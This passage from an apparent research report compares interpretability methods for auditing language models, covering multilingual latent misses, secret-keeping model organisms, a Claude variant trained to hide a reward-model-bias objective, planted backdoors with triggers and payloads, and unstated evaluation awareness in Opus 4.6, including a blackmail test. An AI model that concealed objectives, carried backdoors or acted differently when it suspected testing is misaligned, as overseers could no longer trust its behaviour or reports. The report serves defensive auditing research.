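The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. Karne selected latents in Gemma-3-27B that activated on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels on Neuronpedia described a topic or meaning. The miss rate is how often such a latent failed to activate on another version of the same sentence:

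| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, latents missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the English paraphrase. Karne acknowledges that this exaggerates the gap, because every selected latent already worked on an English and a Russian version. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. Their miss rates were almost equal at layer 16, but at layer 53 the Cyrillic rate was 1.35 times the Latin one. Miss rates at layer 53 therefore rose from English to Serbian Latin to Serbian Cyrillic, and each form is probably rarer in training data than the one before it.

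The misses happened because the latents themselves are less sensitive in some languages, which their labels don't reflect. For example, a latent labelled "Olympic athletes" failed to activate on a Serbian Cyrillic sentence about a skier. Better labels wouldn't have prevented the misses, since the results were nearly the same with two different explainers and after adding back the latents whose labels Karne had filtered out.

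A miss also doesn't show that the model failed to represent the concept. Karne recorded only whether each latent was active at the last token of the sentence. The latent might have been active earlier, a more general latent might have been active instead, or the concept might have been represented too weakly to pass the latent's threshold. Recording the encoder's value before the threshold is applied would show how many misses fell just below it. The same pattern appeared in the 1-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but Karne didn't repeat the label test on another model family.

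### What to freeze before comparing two models

Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus, how they sampled passages, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Researchers comparing two subject models must also keep these choices the same for both and add some items to the list.

The study never varied the judge, so it did not measure how the judge affects scores. The exact version and prompt of both the judge and the explainer should still stay fixed. The method of choosing passages where the latent is inactive also matters, because random ones can make a broad label look perfect.

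Passages should contain the same text for every model, rather than the same number of tokens. Van der Ben and colleagues cut passages to 32 tokens with each model's own tokenizer, so one model's passages can contain more words than another's. The mixture of languages should also stay fixed, and each language should be scored separately. Otherwise, a model that had less Serbian in its training data could look less interpretable overall.

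The activation threshold is the exception. Apertus's threshold of 100 would exclude practically every latent in Pythia, so the two models need different thresholds. The same rule can set both, such as keeping latents that ever account for at least 1% of the activation's length. The models may still lose different shares of their latents, so each score should be reported with separate counts of the latents excluded for never activating and for activating too weakly.

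Evaluators should break detection scores down by decile and average them over several draws. The spread between draws, along with the reseeding noise that Chanin measured for SAEBench, shows how large a difference between the models has to be to be meaningful. Evaluators should also run an untrained copy of each model through the same procedure, since labels for untrained models can score almost as well as labels for trained ones. These steps don't match one model's latents to the other's, so a higher average can still mean only that one SAE contains more single-word latents.

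## Tests on planted knowledge and known concept vectors

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary activation contains, so a label can score well with a judge and still be wrong. To test methods against a known answer, researchers train a model to keep a secret, or build a vector from texts about a chosen concept, and check whether a method recovers what they put in. In 2025, for example, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective so that four teams of researchers could try to find it.

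### Planted features and natural ones

A method that finds a planted feature may not find a natural one, because the planted one can be stronger. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can leave a trace in its activations even on unrelated text, and a method can detect that trace without being good at detecting ordinary concepts. Karvonen and colleagues used secret-keeping models for two of their tests. The developers of those models filled 90% of the fine-tuning data with general chat to make the trace weaker. This helps, but it doesn't show how strong the remaining trace is.

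A concept is easier to detect in a concept vector than in a single activation because averaging removes most of the contribution from other features. In the running example, an activation has 50 features at strength 1 and a weak feature at strength 0.4, which makes up about 5.6% of the activation's length. Suppose a researcher averages 48 such activations and subtracts the average of 48 activations without the weak feature, and the other features differ from text to text. The combined length of the other features falls from about 7.1 to about 1.4, while the weak feature stays at 0.4. The weak feature then makes up about 27% of the vector's length, nearly five times its share in a single activation.

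These tests are still useful even where passing them isn't conclusive, because a method that misses a strong, clean feature is unlikely to find a faint version of it.

### Secret words

The Taboo models are 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT fine-tuned to hint at a secret word such as "moon". Karvonen and colleagues used prompts meant to draw out the word and recorded the models' activations. They then asked one direct question about those activations to an oracle trained from the original Gemma.

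In another test, Secret Side Constraint, the prompt to Llama-3.3-70B contains an encoded instruction. The model has learned to decode and follow the instruction without revealing it.

| Test | Subject model | Where the secret comes from | Oracle | Best interpretability baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Fine-tuning | 21% | 4% |
| Secret Side Constraint | Llama-3.3-70B | The prompt | 59% | 52% |

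The baselines come from Cywiński and colleagues, who built the models. They gave auditing agents five tools that use a model's internals, including SAEs and the logit lens, and tuned a procedure of up to four steps for each secret. The logit lens did best on both tests in the table. On a third test, in which a model has learned the user's gender but denies knowing it, an SAE did best of the five, and the oracle beat that too.

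The oracles did less well against methods that don't use activations, matching or beating them on only two of the three secrets. The best of these methods makes the model continue a user message that begins "The secret is...".

An oracle can score above 21% on Taboo. Karvonen and colleagues got that result by giving it the activations for the whole prompt, and they found that a single well-chosen token worked better. It is unclear what the oracle detects when it succeeds. The logit lens looks for the secret word's own direction and scored only 4%, which suggests that this direction is seldom prominent. The oracle may instead be guessing "moon" from likely hints such as "night" and "tides".

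Each secret-keeping test used one model family, but another audit used two. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, mixed equally with ordinary chat. The oracle received the difference between each model's activations before and after fine-tuning and had to identify what had changed. It performed about as well as an earlier method that needs roughly 100 trial runs to tune.

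Even a shared test like this doesn't compare families reliably, because the same training data can affect two models differently. Of the six fine-tuned models, only the Qwen model trained on financial advice began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. If an oracle scored higher on Qwen, it might be because the planted trait was stronger in that model.

### An audit for a hidden objective

An auditor usually wants to know why a model behaves oddly in many ways, which involves more than finding a single fact such as a secret word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this kind of audit on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that has a hidden motive. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. According to the fake study, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that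 contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide this.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the run, it could talk to the model, search the model's training data, or use an SAE or an NLA. To succeed, it had to show in its final report that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd behaviours.

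In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA was clearly better than the alternatives here, but most audits that used it still failed. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate and ran the NLA over the response, which produced descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

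Access to training data changed how the methods ranked. When agents could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. When they could also search the later training data, they did worse because they expected the cause to be there and mostly looked in the wrong place. The NLA helped in that setting, but the SAE didn't reliably help in any setting.

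The SAE had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias, which connects them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had deliberately trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text without the invented documents. Generic text contains plenty of recipes and chocolate but hardly ever mentions reward-model biases, so the missing latent is an example of the rare-feature problem in a realistic setting. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the documents, so the failure comes from the SAE's training data at least as much as from its design.

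The NLA trained on the same generic text, but it started as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned the fake study. It could therefore have mentioned reward-model biases after detecting only an out-of-place chocolate recipe, even if the activation did not contain the broader concept. This hardly matters for auditing, since anyone with access to a model's activations can usually copy its weights too, but it matters a great deal for comparing methods. Starting the NLA from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how much of its lead comes from the audited model's weights. This test looks feasible because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this closely.

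The choice of layer also relied on knowing the answer in advance. The researchers trained the SAE and the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a reward-model-bias feature. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way up often mentioned specific biases but never the concept behind them. The same team used that depth to compare NLAs on three Claude models, so an auditor who followed that practice would have missed the root cause.

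Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that the researchers had extended to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, because the old rubric undervalued it. This change is more likely to benefit an NLA than a search tool. The NLA mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours to a cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

### Training a model to write activating text

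An NLA's description has to go through a second trained network, or a judge, before anyone knows whether it is any good. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, avoid this by having a language model write examples instead of descriptions. They call it a MAEM, for maximally-activating example metamodel. Given a direction $v$, it writes a text $x$, and its score is

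$$s(v,x) = \max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big),$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the subject model's activation at token $t$ of the new text. The score is high if any token in the text produces an activation that points in nearly the same direction as $v$. Anyone can check it by running the subject model on the text.

The MAEM starts as a copy of the subject model, here Qwen3.6-27B, and receives the direction in the same way as an activation oracle. Training has two stages:

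1. The MAEM learns to reproduce the text that goes with a direction, from 8 million pairs. Half the directions are ordinary activations, paired with the text that produced them. The other half come from SAE latents, paired with passages that strongly activate them.
2. In 300 steps of reinforcement learning, it writes eight texts for each of 2,048 directions per step. The reward is the score above, computed over the last 16 tokens, with a small penalty for length.

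Neither stage needs labels. On 486 activations that the MAEM had not trained on, a single generated text had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 with the target, and the best of eight averaged 0.82. The best passage in a 10-million-token corpus averaged 0.57. Each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025, so if that rate continued, a search would need roughly 10 billion tokens to reach 0.82. That estimate is this report's, since the researchers stopped at 10 million tokens and don't extrapolate.

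A high cosine similarity with an ordinary activation mostly means that the MAEM has rewritten the original passage. For example, one passage discussed the efficiency of solar modules and ended in "the productive future R&D". One of the texts the MAEM produced for it discussed the cost of solar electricity and ended in "the promising future R&D". The MAEM is designed to invert text in this way, so the match shows that the training worked, but not that the MAEM reveals anything beyond the text.

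### Identifying known vectors

Concept vectors are a better test of the method because they don't come from a single passage. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built a vector for each concept in an AxBench set by difference in means, using 48 texts with the concept and 48 without it. They also used 119 vectors that steer a model towards a persona, such as a narcissist or an AI that resists shutdown. The MAEM had not trained on either kind of vector. GPT-5.6 Sol read eight texts from each method and picked the concept from ten options, so guessing would score about 10%.

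| Method | 334 concepts about text | All 500 concepts | 119 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| NLA | 92.8% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| J-lens | 85.3% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Corpus search | 61.4% | 48.8% | 51.3% |
| New texts written about the concept | 99.4% | 91.4% | 99.2% |

The MAEM's lead over the NLA in the first column could be due to chance ($p = 0.06$), and the NLA is slightly ahead on personas. Both methods clearly beat the J-lens and corpus search. The J-lens produced only its ten top-ranked words, which another model summarized briefly for the judge.

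The 95.8% figure excludes concepts about computer code and mathematics, on which every method did much worse. The MAEM identified 42% of the mathematical concepts and the NLA identified 50%. The texts in the bottom row of the table are known to be about the concept, so their score serves as a ceiling, and for mathematics it was also only 50%. Much of the shortfall on mathematics must therefore come from the judge or the concepts themselves.

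All the vectors in a genre are built with the same concept-free texts, so they resemble one another (median cosine 0.73). The judge's wrong options came from the same genre, which makes the test harder than it looks. But averaging makes the test easier, because each concept is far more prominent than it would be in a single activation. The high scores therefore show that these methods can name a clear direction, but they don't show whether the methods can find a faint one.

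### Planted backdoors

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also planted backdoors in Qwen3.6-27B. Each backdoor used two vectors to make a tiny change to one layer. The read vector detects a trigger in the input, and the write vector pushes the output towards a payload. After "Norway", for example, one altered model wrote "rage, hate, destroy".

Given only the write vector, the MAEM named a payload word in 85% of its texts for the 32 backdoors whose trigger was an ordinary word. The rate was 2% for a search of 320 million tokens, which was tested on only 16 of those backdoors. Given the read vector, the MAEM named the trigger in 69% of its texts, compared with 49% for the search. When the trigger was a three-digit code, the MAEM never found it in 256 attempts for each choice of sign. It wrote about equations and running totals, but always with the wrong digits.

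These rates are upper limits. Reversing the signs of both vectors leaves the backdoor unchanged, so a researcher can't tell which sign to use. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried both and kept whichever did better. Averaged over both signs, the rate for word triggers falls from 69% to 35%.

The results on the write vectors also show a problem with using cosine to check the MAEM's texts. Most of these texts named the payload, but their average best cosine was 0.066, about what a corpus search achieves for a random direction. The passages from the corpus search almost never named the payload, yet their cosine was higher, at 0.088, so the check would have favoured the wrong texts. Cosine can confirm that a text activates a direction, but a low score doesn't mean that the text has missed the concept.

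### Unstated concepts in ordinary activations

The researchers tested whether success on clean vectors carries over to activations by using prompts that imply a concept without stating it. One passage implies war by mentioning a telegram, a ration book and a photograph. Other prompts ask two-step questions, such as which ocean borders the country most famous for Carnival, which require the model to identify Brazil first. A method succeeded if any of its eight outputs contained the word for the implied concept.

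| Method | Implied concept | Intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| NLA | 48.0% | 81.5% |
| J-lens, one layer | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| J-lens, eight layers combined | 15.7% | 41.3% |
| Corpus search | 8.8% | 31.5% |

The NLA did about as well as the MAEM on concept vectors, but it does much better here. Its outputs are about four times as long, which gives it more chances to include the word, but it kept most of its lead when the researchers cut its outputs to 64 tokens. Testing only on concept vectors would not have shown this difference.

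The J-lens results depend heavily on which layers are used. On the two-step questions, it scored 25.0% with layers 28–42 combined and 58.7% with layers 42–56 combined. The MAEM could use only layer 42, the one layer it was trained on, and the J-lens often detects the answer to the first step only in later layers.

Some of the MAEM's answers look like guesses based on the rest of the prompt. For the Carnival question, seven of its eight texts named Jamaica, while all eight NLA descriptions named Brazil. In another test, the subject model copied a neutral sentence after an instruction that either told it to focus on a topic or only mentioned the topic. The MAEM named the topic in 57% of cases when the instruction only mentioned it, and in 24% when the instruction said to focus on it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge that the MAEM may be detecting what is prominent in the prompt rather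 than what the model is concentrating on.

### Rare latents and weak activations

SAE latents give the clearest view of the MAEM's failures. The researchers gave it the encoder directions of 512 latents from an SAE that it had not trained on, then checked whether its texts activated them. They sorted the latents by how often each activates in ordinary text:

| Latents | Activated by one of 8 texts | Activated by one of 64 texts | Peak with 8 texts, as a share of the corpus peak (median) |
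|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest quarter | 62% | 76% | 23% |
| Second quarter | 97% | 99% | 94% |
| Third quarter | 98% | 99% | 92% |
| Most common quarter | 98% | 100% | 89% |

Thirty-three of the latents (6.5%) did not activate on any of the 64 texts, and 31 of those 33 were in the rarest quarter. Failures also depended on the kind of latent. The MAEM failed on 29% of latents for lists and tables but only 0.1% of latents for topics.

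Results were much worse on an SAE with 2 million latents, even though the MAEM had trained on other latents from the same SAE. Eight texts activated a latent 18% of the time for the rarest quarter of latents and 79% of the time for the most common quarter. The researchers suspect that the larger SAE's latents are more specific, but they didn't test this.

They also suggest that some directions don't contain enough information about the context in which a latent activates. A direction might indicate "third row of a table" without indicating what sort of table. In that case, NLAs and activation oracles should fail on the same latents. Running all three methods on the 33 latents above would test this with little effort.

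The MAEM's texts can activate a latent without explaining it well. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote labels from these texts, a judge using the labels recognised 38% of the passages that activate a latent, compared with 71% when the labels were written from corpus passages. For one latent that responds to reports of scientific findings, the MAEM kept writing about analyses that had identified dozens of known compounds, and the label described only those analyses. The MAEM's reward favours the single best text and does not depend on variety.

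Labels based on corpus passages were enough to recognise only 37% of the passages that activated each latent most weakly, and labels based on the MAEM's texts scored 27 points lower. The test passages came from a corpus, which favours the corpus labels. Even so, a method that trains a model to find the strongest example gives little help in recognising weak ones.

All of these results come from one subject model, one layer and one trained MAEM. Because every method worked on the same model, differences between their scores aren't due to model size. But we can't tell from these results whether the MAEM would rank the same on a smaller Qwen or a different model family. De Schamphelaere and colleagues leave open whether the method transfers to other architectures.

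### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Auditors of a real model have no planted answer to check their explanations against, but they occasionally find evidence of the cause afterwards. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, as if the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found training data that matched.

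No such check is possible for evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested, because a model may hold this belief without saying so and nobody can observe it directly. For each transcript, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses. A grader then decided whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On a sample of 186 descriptions, the grader agreed with two of the researchers 97% of the time.

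As a control, they applied the measure to 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it flagged two of them (4%). Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA may have picked up their subject rather than a suspicion of being tested. Taking this as a rough noise floor, they found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. Anthropic reports rates of 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

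The noise floor is uncertain, because two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 14%. A rate just above 5% in an evaluation is therefore weak evidence. The 26% rate is much harder to attribute to noise, but some descriptions named the benchmark's format, which the NLA could have recognised from fragments of the text.

The researchers also tried to change the belief to see whether the measure changed too. They rewrote prompts to sound more realistic, for example by turning an exam question into a message from a chemist who needed help. Across 11 evaluations, the rate fell or stayed the same, though several changes were within the noise. In another experiment, on six evaluations, adding a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the rate every time, and subtracting it lowered the rate every time.

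Both results fit the claim that the NLA detects the belief, but each has another possible explanation. Rewriting a prompt changes the text as well as the model's belief about it, so the NLA may be responding to the text. The researchers planted the added vector, so the NLA may only be detecting what they put in.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the measure relative because they have shown only that it moves in the expected direction. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the NLA rate was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test, so the measure must have missed some clear cases. Even descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention the suspicion.

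Sampling 50 tokens is also an arbitrary choice. If flags occur independently, sampling 100 tokens would raise a rate of 26% to about 45% without any change in the model. Rates for two versions of a prompt are still comparable if both use the same number of tokens. Comparing rates between two models is riskier, because each would have its own NLA with its own tendency to mention tests.

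## Separating the method's contribution from the model's

To find out how much of a gain comes from the method, researchers have to run every method on every model, which statisticians call a crossed design. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to choose the scale, keep everything else equal and get enough models to generalise from.

### The terms of a crossed design

Write $y_{ms}$ for the score of method $m$ on subject model $s$. The standard breakdown is

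$$y_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms} + \varepsilon_{ms}.$$

- $\mu$ is the overall mean, across all methods and models.
- $\alpha_m$ is the method effect, or how far method $m$ lies above or below the mean when averaged over the models.
- $\beta_s$ is the model effect. It covers everything that makes features easier or harder to detect in model $s$, such as its width or its training data.
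- $\gamma_{ms}$ is the interaction, the extra that one method gains or loses on one particular model. A method that relies on the subject model to write descriptions might have a positive interaction with large models.
- $\varepsilon_{ms}$ is error, including luck in the choice of test passages and in the random seed for training.

Now suppose a team tests a new method on a new model and compares the result with the old method's score on the old model. The difference is

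$$y_{22} - y_{11} = (\alpha_2 - \alpha_1) + (\beta_2 - \beta_1) + (\gamma_{22} - \gamma_{11}) + (\varepsilon_{22} - \varepsilon_{11}).$$

The team has one number and four unknowns, so any method effect, even a negative one, fits the data as long as the other terms make up the difference. Testing on more passages doesn't help, because it only shrinks the last term.

### An invented two-by-two example

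The scores in this table are invented. They could be AUROCs, where guessing gives 0.50.

| | 7B model | 70B model | Gain from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| New method | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Gain from the method | 0.04 | 0.06 | |

A paper that reported only the new method on the 70B model would show a gain of 0.18 over the old result, from 0.60 to 0.78. How much of that gain is credited to the method depends on which one changes first, the method or the model. Changing the method first adds 0.04, and then changing the model adds 0.14. Changing the model first adds 0.12, and then changing the method adds 0.06. Averaged over both orders, the method contributes 0.05 and the model 0.13, so the method accounts for 28% of the gain.

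The interaction is the difference between the method's two gains, 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.02, the method effect also has a standard error of 0.02, because it averages two differences. The interaction subtracts one difference from the other, so its standard error is 0.04. The new method is therefore probably better on average, with a 95% interval for the average gain from about 0.01 to 0.09. The interval for the interaction runs from −0.06 to 0.10, so the data neither establish that the new method benefits more from scale nor rule out a large extra benefit. An interaction of 0.02 would be two standard errors from zero only with about 16 times as much test data.

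The estimated share, 28% of the gain, is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 45%.

A team that can't run all four cells should at least run the old method on the new model. This third cell shows that the new method improves the score by 0.06 on the 70B model, which is all someone auditing that model needs to know. It doesn't show whether the new method would help on the 7B model. The team should also rerun the old method rather than rely on a published score, which may come from a different corpus or judge.

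Using the same test concepts in every cell reduces the error without requiring extra resources. If the four errors then have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.014 for the method effect and 0.028 for the interaction. The interaction would still be indistinguishable from zero.

### Two published crossings

Pepper and colleagues published enough scores to repeat this calculation on real data. The table repeats the earlier shares of generated texts that activated a latent, and adds standard errors in brackets and a third row for an adapter that includes a low-rank matrix.

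| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained patching | 36.4% (0.6) | 48.1% (1.5) |
| Scale-and-bias adapter | 59.2% (0.6) | 66.8% (1.3) |
| Adapter with low-rank matrix | 55.2% (0.6) | 69.7% (1.3) |

Switching from untrained patching on the small model to the scale-and-bias adapter on the large one gains 30.4 points, about 21 from the method and 10 from the model. The adapter's advantage over untrained patching is 4.1 points smaller on the 70B model, with a standard error of about 2.2, while the low-rank matrix's advantage is 2.8 points larger. Neither difference between model sizes is clearly distinct from zero, and the same study could support the claim that training matters less at scale or more, depending on which adapter counts as the method.

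The comparison between the two adapters is more conclusive. The simpler one scores 4.0 points higher at 8B and 2.9 points lower at 70B, a change of 6.9 points with a standard error of about 2. As before, "the model" includes its SAE and layer. The simpler adapter scored slightly higher on a detection test of the same 70B latents, so the ranking also depends on the metric.

A larger table of results lets us split the variation in scores between methods and models instead of reporting a single gain. Wang and colleagues reported average steering scores for five SAE designs on three models. Before they selected latents for steering, differences between designs account for 46% of the variation among the 15 averages, differences between models for 40%, and design-model interaction plus noise for the remaining 14%. After selection, the figures are 37%, 24% and 38%. Without repeated seeds, we can't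 tell how much of the 38% is interaction.

### Floors and ceilings

A raw score treats a gain of 0.04 as equally impressive on every model. But if the best achievable score on the 7B model is 0.80, the old method had only 0.20 left to gain there. To allow for this, one can rescale each score by the floor and ceiling for its model:

$$r_{ms} = \frac{y_{ms} - \text{floor}_s}{\text{ceiling}_s - \text{floor}_s}.$$

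With a floor of 0.50 for both models and ceilings of 0.80 and 0.92, the invented scores become:

| | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| New method | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The total gain is now 0.33, with 0.14 from the method and 0.20 from the model (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The method's share has risen from 28% to 41% without any change in the data.

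The floor matters at least as much as the ceiling. Heap and colleagues found that scores on untrained models can rise with model size. If untrained copies of the 7B and 70B models score 0.50 and 0.58, using those scores as the floors raises the method's share to 61%, because part of the larger model's apparent benefit was present before training. The interaction also depends on the scale. With the original floors, it would change sign if the 70B model's ceiling were above 0.95 instead of 0.92.

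A team that chooses its scale after seeing the results can therefore report 28%, 41% or 61%. A team should state in advance which scale it will use and how it will measure the floors and ceilings. Raw scores are better for estimating how many cases an auditor will catch, and rescaled scores for estimating how much of the available information a method extracts. The new method's lead on each model is a safer claim than any of these shares, because it holds for every choice of floor and ceiling.

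Ceilings are hard to measure. A probe trained on plentiful labels from the same activations gives a reasonable estimate, but another method may score higher. The Taboo baseline that Pepper and colleagues use isn't a true ceiling either. Rescaling also magnifies noise, so even if the floors and ceilings are exact, an error of 0.02 becomes 0.067 on the 7B model and 0.048 on the 70B model.

### What else to hold equal

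The equation only attributes gains correctly if the method and the model are the only things that change between cells. The main controls are:

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same explainer and judge in every cell | Better wording or more lenient grading |
| A language model that reads the text but no activations | An answer inferred from the passage |
| The same method on a subject model with random weights | Structure that was already in the text |
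| Matched dictionary width | More latents to choose from |
| Matched training data and compute | A longer or more expensive training run |
| The same relative layer in every model | A layer that happens to suit one method |
| Several training seeds per cell | One lucky run |
| Equal tuning for every method | More attempts at a good score |

Some of these controls conflict. Using the same number of latents on every model, for example, gives wider models fewer latents per dimension, so researchers should train with at least two latent counts on each model. Matching the number of training examples doesn't match compute, because each example takes more compute on a larger model. Reporting scores at several points in training lets readers compare the methods at equal numbers of examples or at equal compute.

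van der Ben and colleagues show how an unmatched control can end up in the method effect. They attributed 15% of the variance in detection scores on Apertus-8B to SAE design, compared with 1% on Pythia. But the three Apertus SAEs differed in more than design. The Matryoshka SAE had 51,200 latents, while the other two had 65,536. It also trained for 300,000 steps, against 140,000 for BatchTopK and 200,000 for ReLU, with the same batch size. The Pythia SAEs all had the same width. Some of the 15% may therefore come from width or training time.

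Activation readers complicate the first two controls because researchers usually build a different reader from each subject model. The text-only baseline in each cell should therefore be as capable as that cell's reader. Comparing a 70B reader with an 8B text-only baseline would give the method credit for the larger model's general knowledge, including whatever helps it with text inversion.

Matching the relative layer across models isn't enough on its own, because the most informative depth can vary with the concept, as in the hidden-objective audit. Testing several depths in every model would show whether a method's advantage depends on the layer.

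Equal tuning is easy to overlook. If six settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.02, the highest score will be about 0.025 too high on average, which is half the method effect in the invented example. Pepper and colleagues handled this well by giving every method six candidate descriptions per vector, then using different random seeds for choosing the best candidate and for reporting its score.

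Tests with planted features also need to control for how the features are planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applies four interpretability techniques to 61 "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a quirk. The models span two base architectures and seven training methods, and are matched on how often they display the quirk. They still differed widely in how easy they were to interpret, and the ranking of training methods rarely carried over from one architecture to the other. A benchmark that plants its feature in only one way may therefore measure how well a technique suits that way of planting. Matching behaviour also doesn't guarantee that the quirk is equally strong in the activations.

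### Adding feature strength

None of this shows whether a method is good at detecting weak features. To test that, an evaluation must include strength as a third factor, applying each method to the same concepts at several known strengths on each model.

Researchers can set a feature's strength by adding its direction to activations from ordinary text, at a chosen percentage of the activation's length. Using a percentage accounts for differences in activation scale between models, and the ordinary text supplies other features that may mask the added one. Injected signals can be unnatural, so a second test should use passages that really contain the concept, grouped by the feature's strength. A separate procedure has to estimate that strength, because grouping passages with one of the methods being compared would favour that method.

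Next, the researchers set the same false-positive rate for every method on every model. They run each detector on passages without the feature and choose a cut-off that gives a positive result on, say, 1% of them. They then measure recall at each strength. Some of the passages without the feature should contain related concepts, or a detector that responds to the general topic will seem more accurate than it is. There should also be many passages, because a cut-off that lets through 10 of 1,000 could have a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. For activation readers, the cut-off can apply to the probability of answering "Yes".

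The earlier interference calculation, with 50 strong features and models of 2,000 and 8,000 dimensions, predicts what such detection curves might look like for sign matching and the full dot product. With 1% false positives, recall would be:

| Feature strength | Signs, narrow | Dot product, narrow | Signs, wide | Dot product, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 5% | 6% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 14% | 24% | 58% |
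| 0.4 | 24% | 58% | 81% | over 99% |
| 0.8 | 81% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

At feature strength 0.2, the better method's advantage is 8 points on the narrow model and 34 on the wide one, so a researcher who tested only that strength might conclude that the method benefits from scale. At strength 0.4, the advantage is 34 points on the narrow model and about 18 on the wide one, which suggests the opposite. At 0.8, the methods are nearly tied on the wide model, so a benchmark of prominent concepts would show almost no difference between them there.

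The curves are much simpler to compare by the strength each detector needs to reach 50% recall. Sign matching needs 0.58 on the narrow model and 0.29 on the wide one, while the dot product needs 0.37 and 0.18. Sign matching needs about 1.6 times as much strength as the dot product on either model, and both methods need about twice as much on the narrow model as on the wide one, so the apparent interaction disappears on this scale. Real curves won't be this regular, but reporting this strength would at least keep an easy test from hiding a difference between methods.

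### Families, concepts and training runs

Model sizes have a natural order, so a study can measure how results change as size increases, but families such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen have no such order. A study that tests only a 2B Gemma and an 8B Llama can't separate the effect of size from the effect of family, however many passages it uses. To measure the effect of size within families, it needs at least two sizes in each.

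Mixed-effects models are the usual way to analyse such data. *A surprisal--duration trade-off across and within the world's languages* (2021) defines their components. A fixed effect is one coefficient that applies to the whole dataset. A random intercept is a shift shared by all the data from one group, such as a language, and the analysis estimates how much these shifts vary between groups. A random slope lets the effect of a variable differ between groups.

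For passages that contain the feature, a model for the full design could be

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{detected}) = \mu + \alpha_m + b_m \ln(\text{size}) + d_m \ln(\text{strength}) + F + M + G + C + H + P + R.$$

The first four terms are fixed effects. If $b_m$ differs between two methods, one benefits more from size than the other, and $d_m$ does the same for strength. The capital letters are random effects:

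- $F$ and $M$ are shifts for the family and for the individual model within it.
- $G$ is a shift for each combination of method and model that size doesn't explain.
- $C$ and $H$ are shifts for the concept and for each combination of method and concept.
- $P$ is a shift for the passage, which every method reads.
- $R$ is a shift for the training run.

Concepts should be random effects because researchers want to generalize beyond the concepts they tested. Leaving out $H$ can make a result look far too certain. If the new method's advantage varies between concepts with a standard deviation of 0.10, its average advantage over 25 concepts has a standard error of at least 0.02, even with a million passages per concept. SAE latents can't replace concepts here because each SAE has its own latents, which don't match up between models. This is why van der Ben and colleagues had to compare whole distributions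 of scores across SAE designs.

Including the term for passages can make comparisons between methods more precise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared the accuracy of six language models on 1,497 shared questions from 14 subjects. The first analysis included a random effect for subject but not for question, and the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding a random effect for question reduced it to 0.0130, because the analysis could then account for some questions being hard for every model. The same should hold for interpretability methods applied to the same passages.

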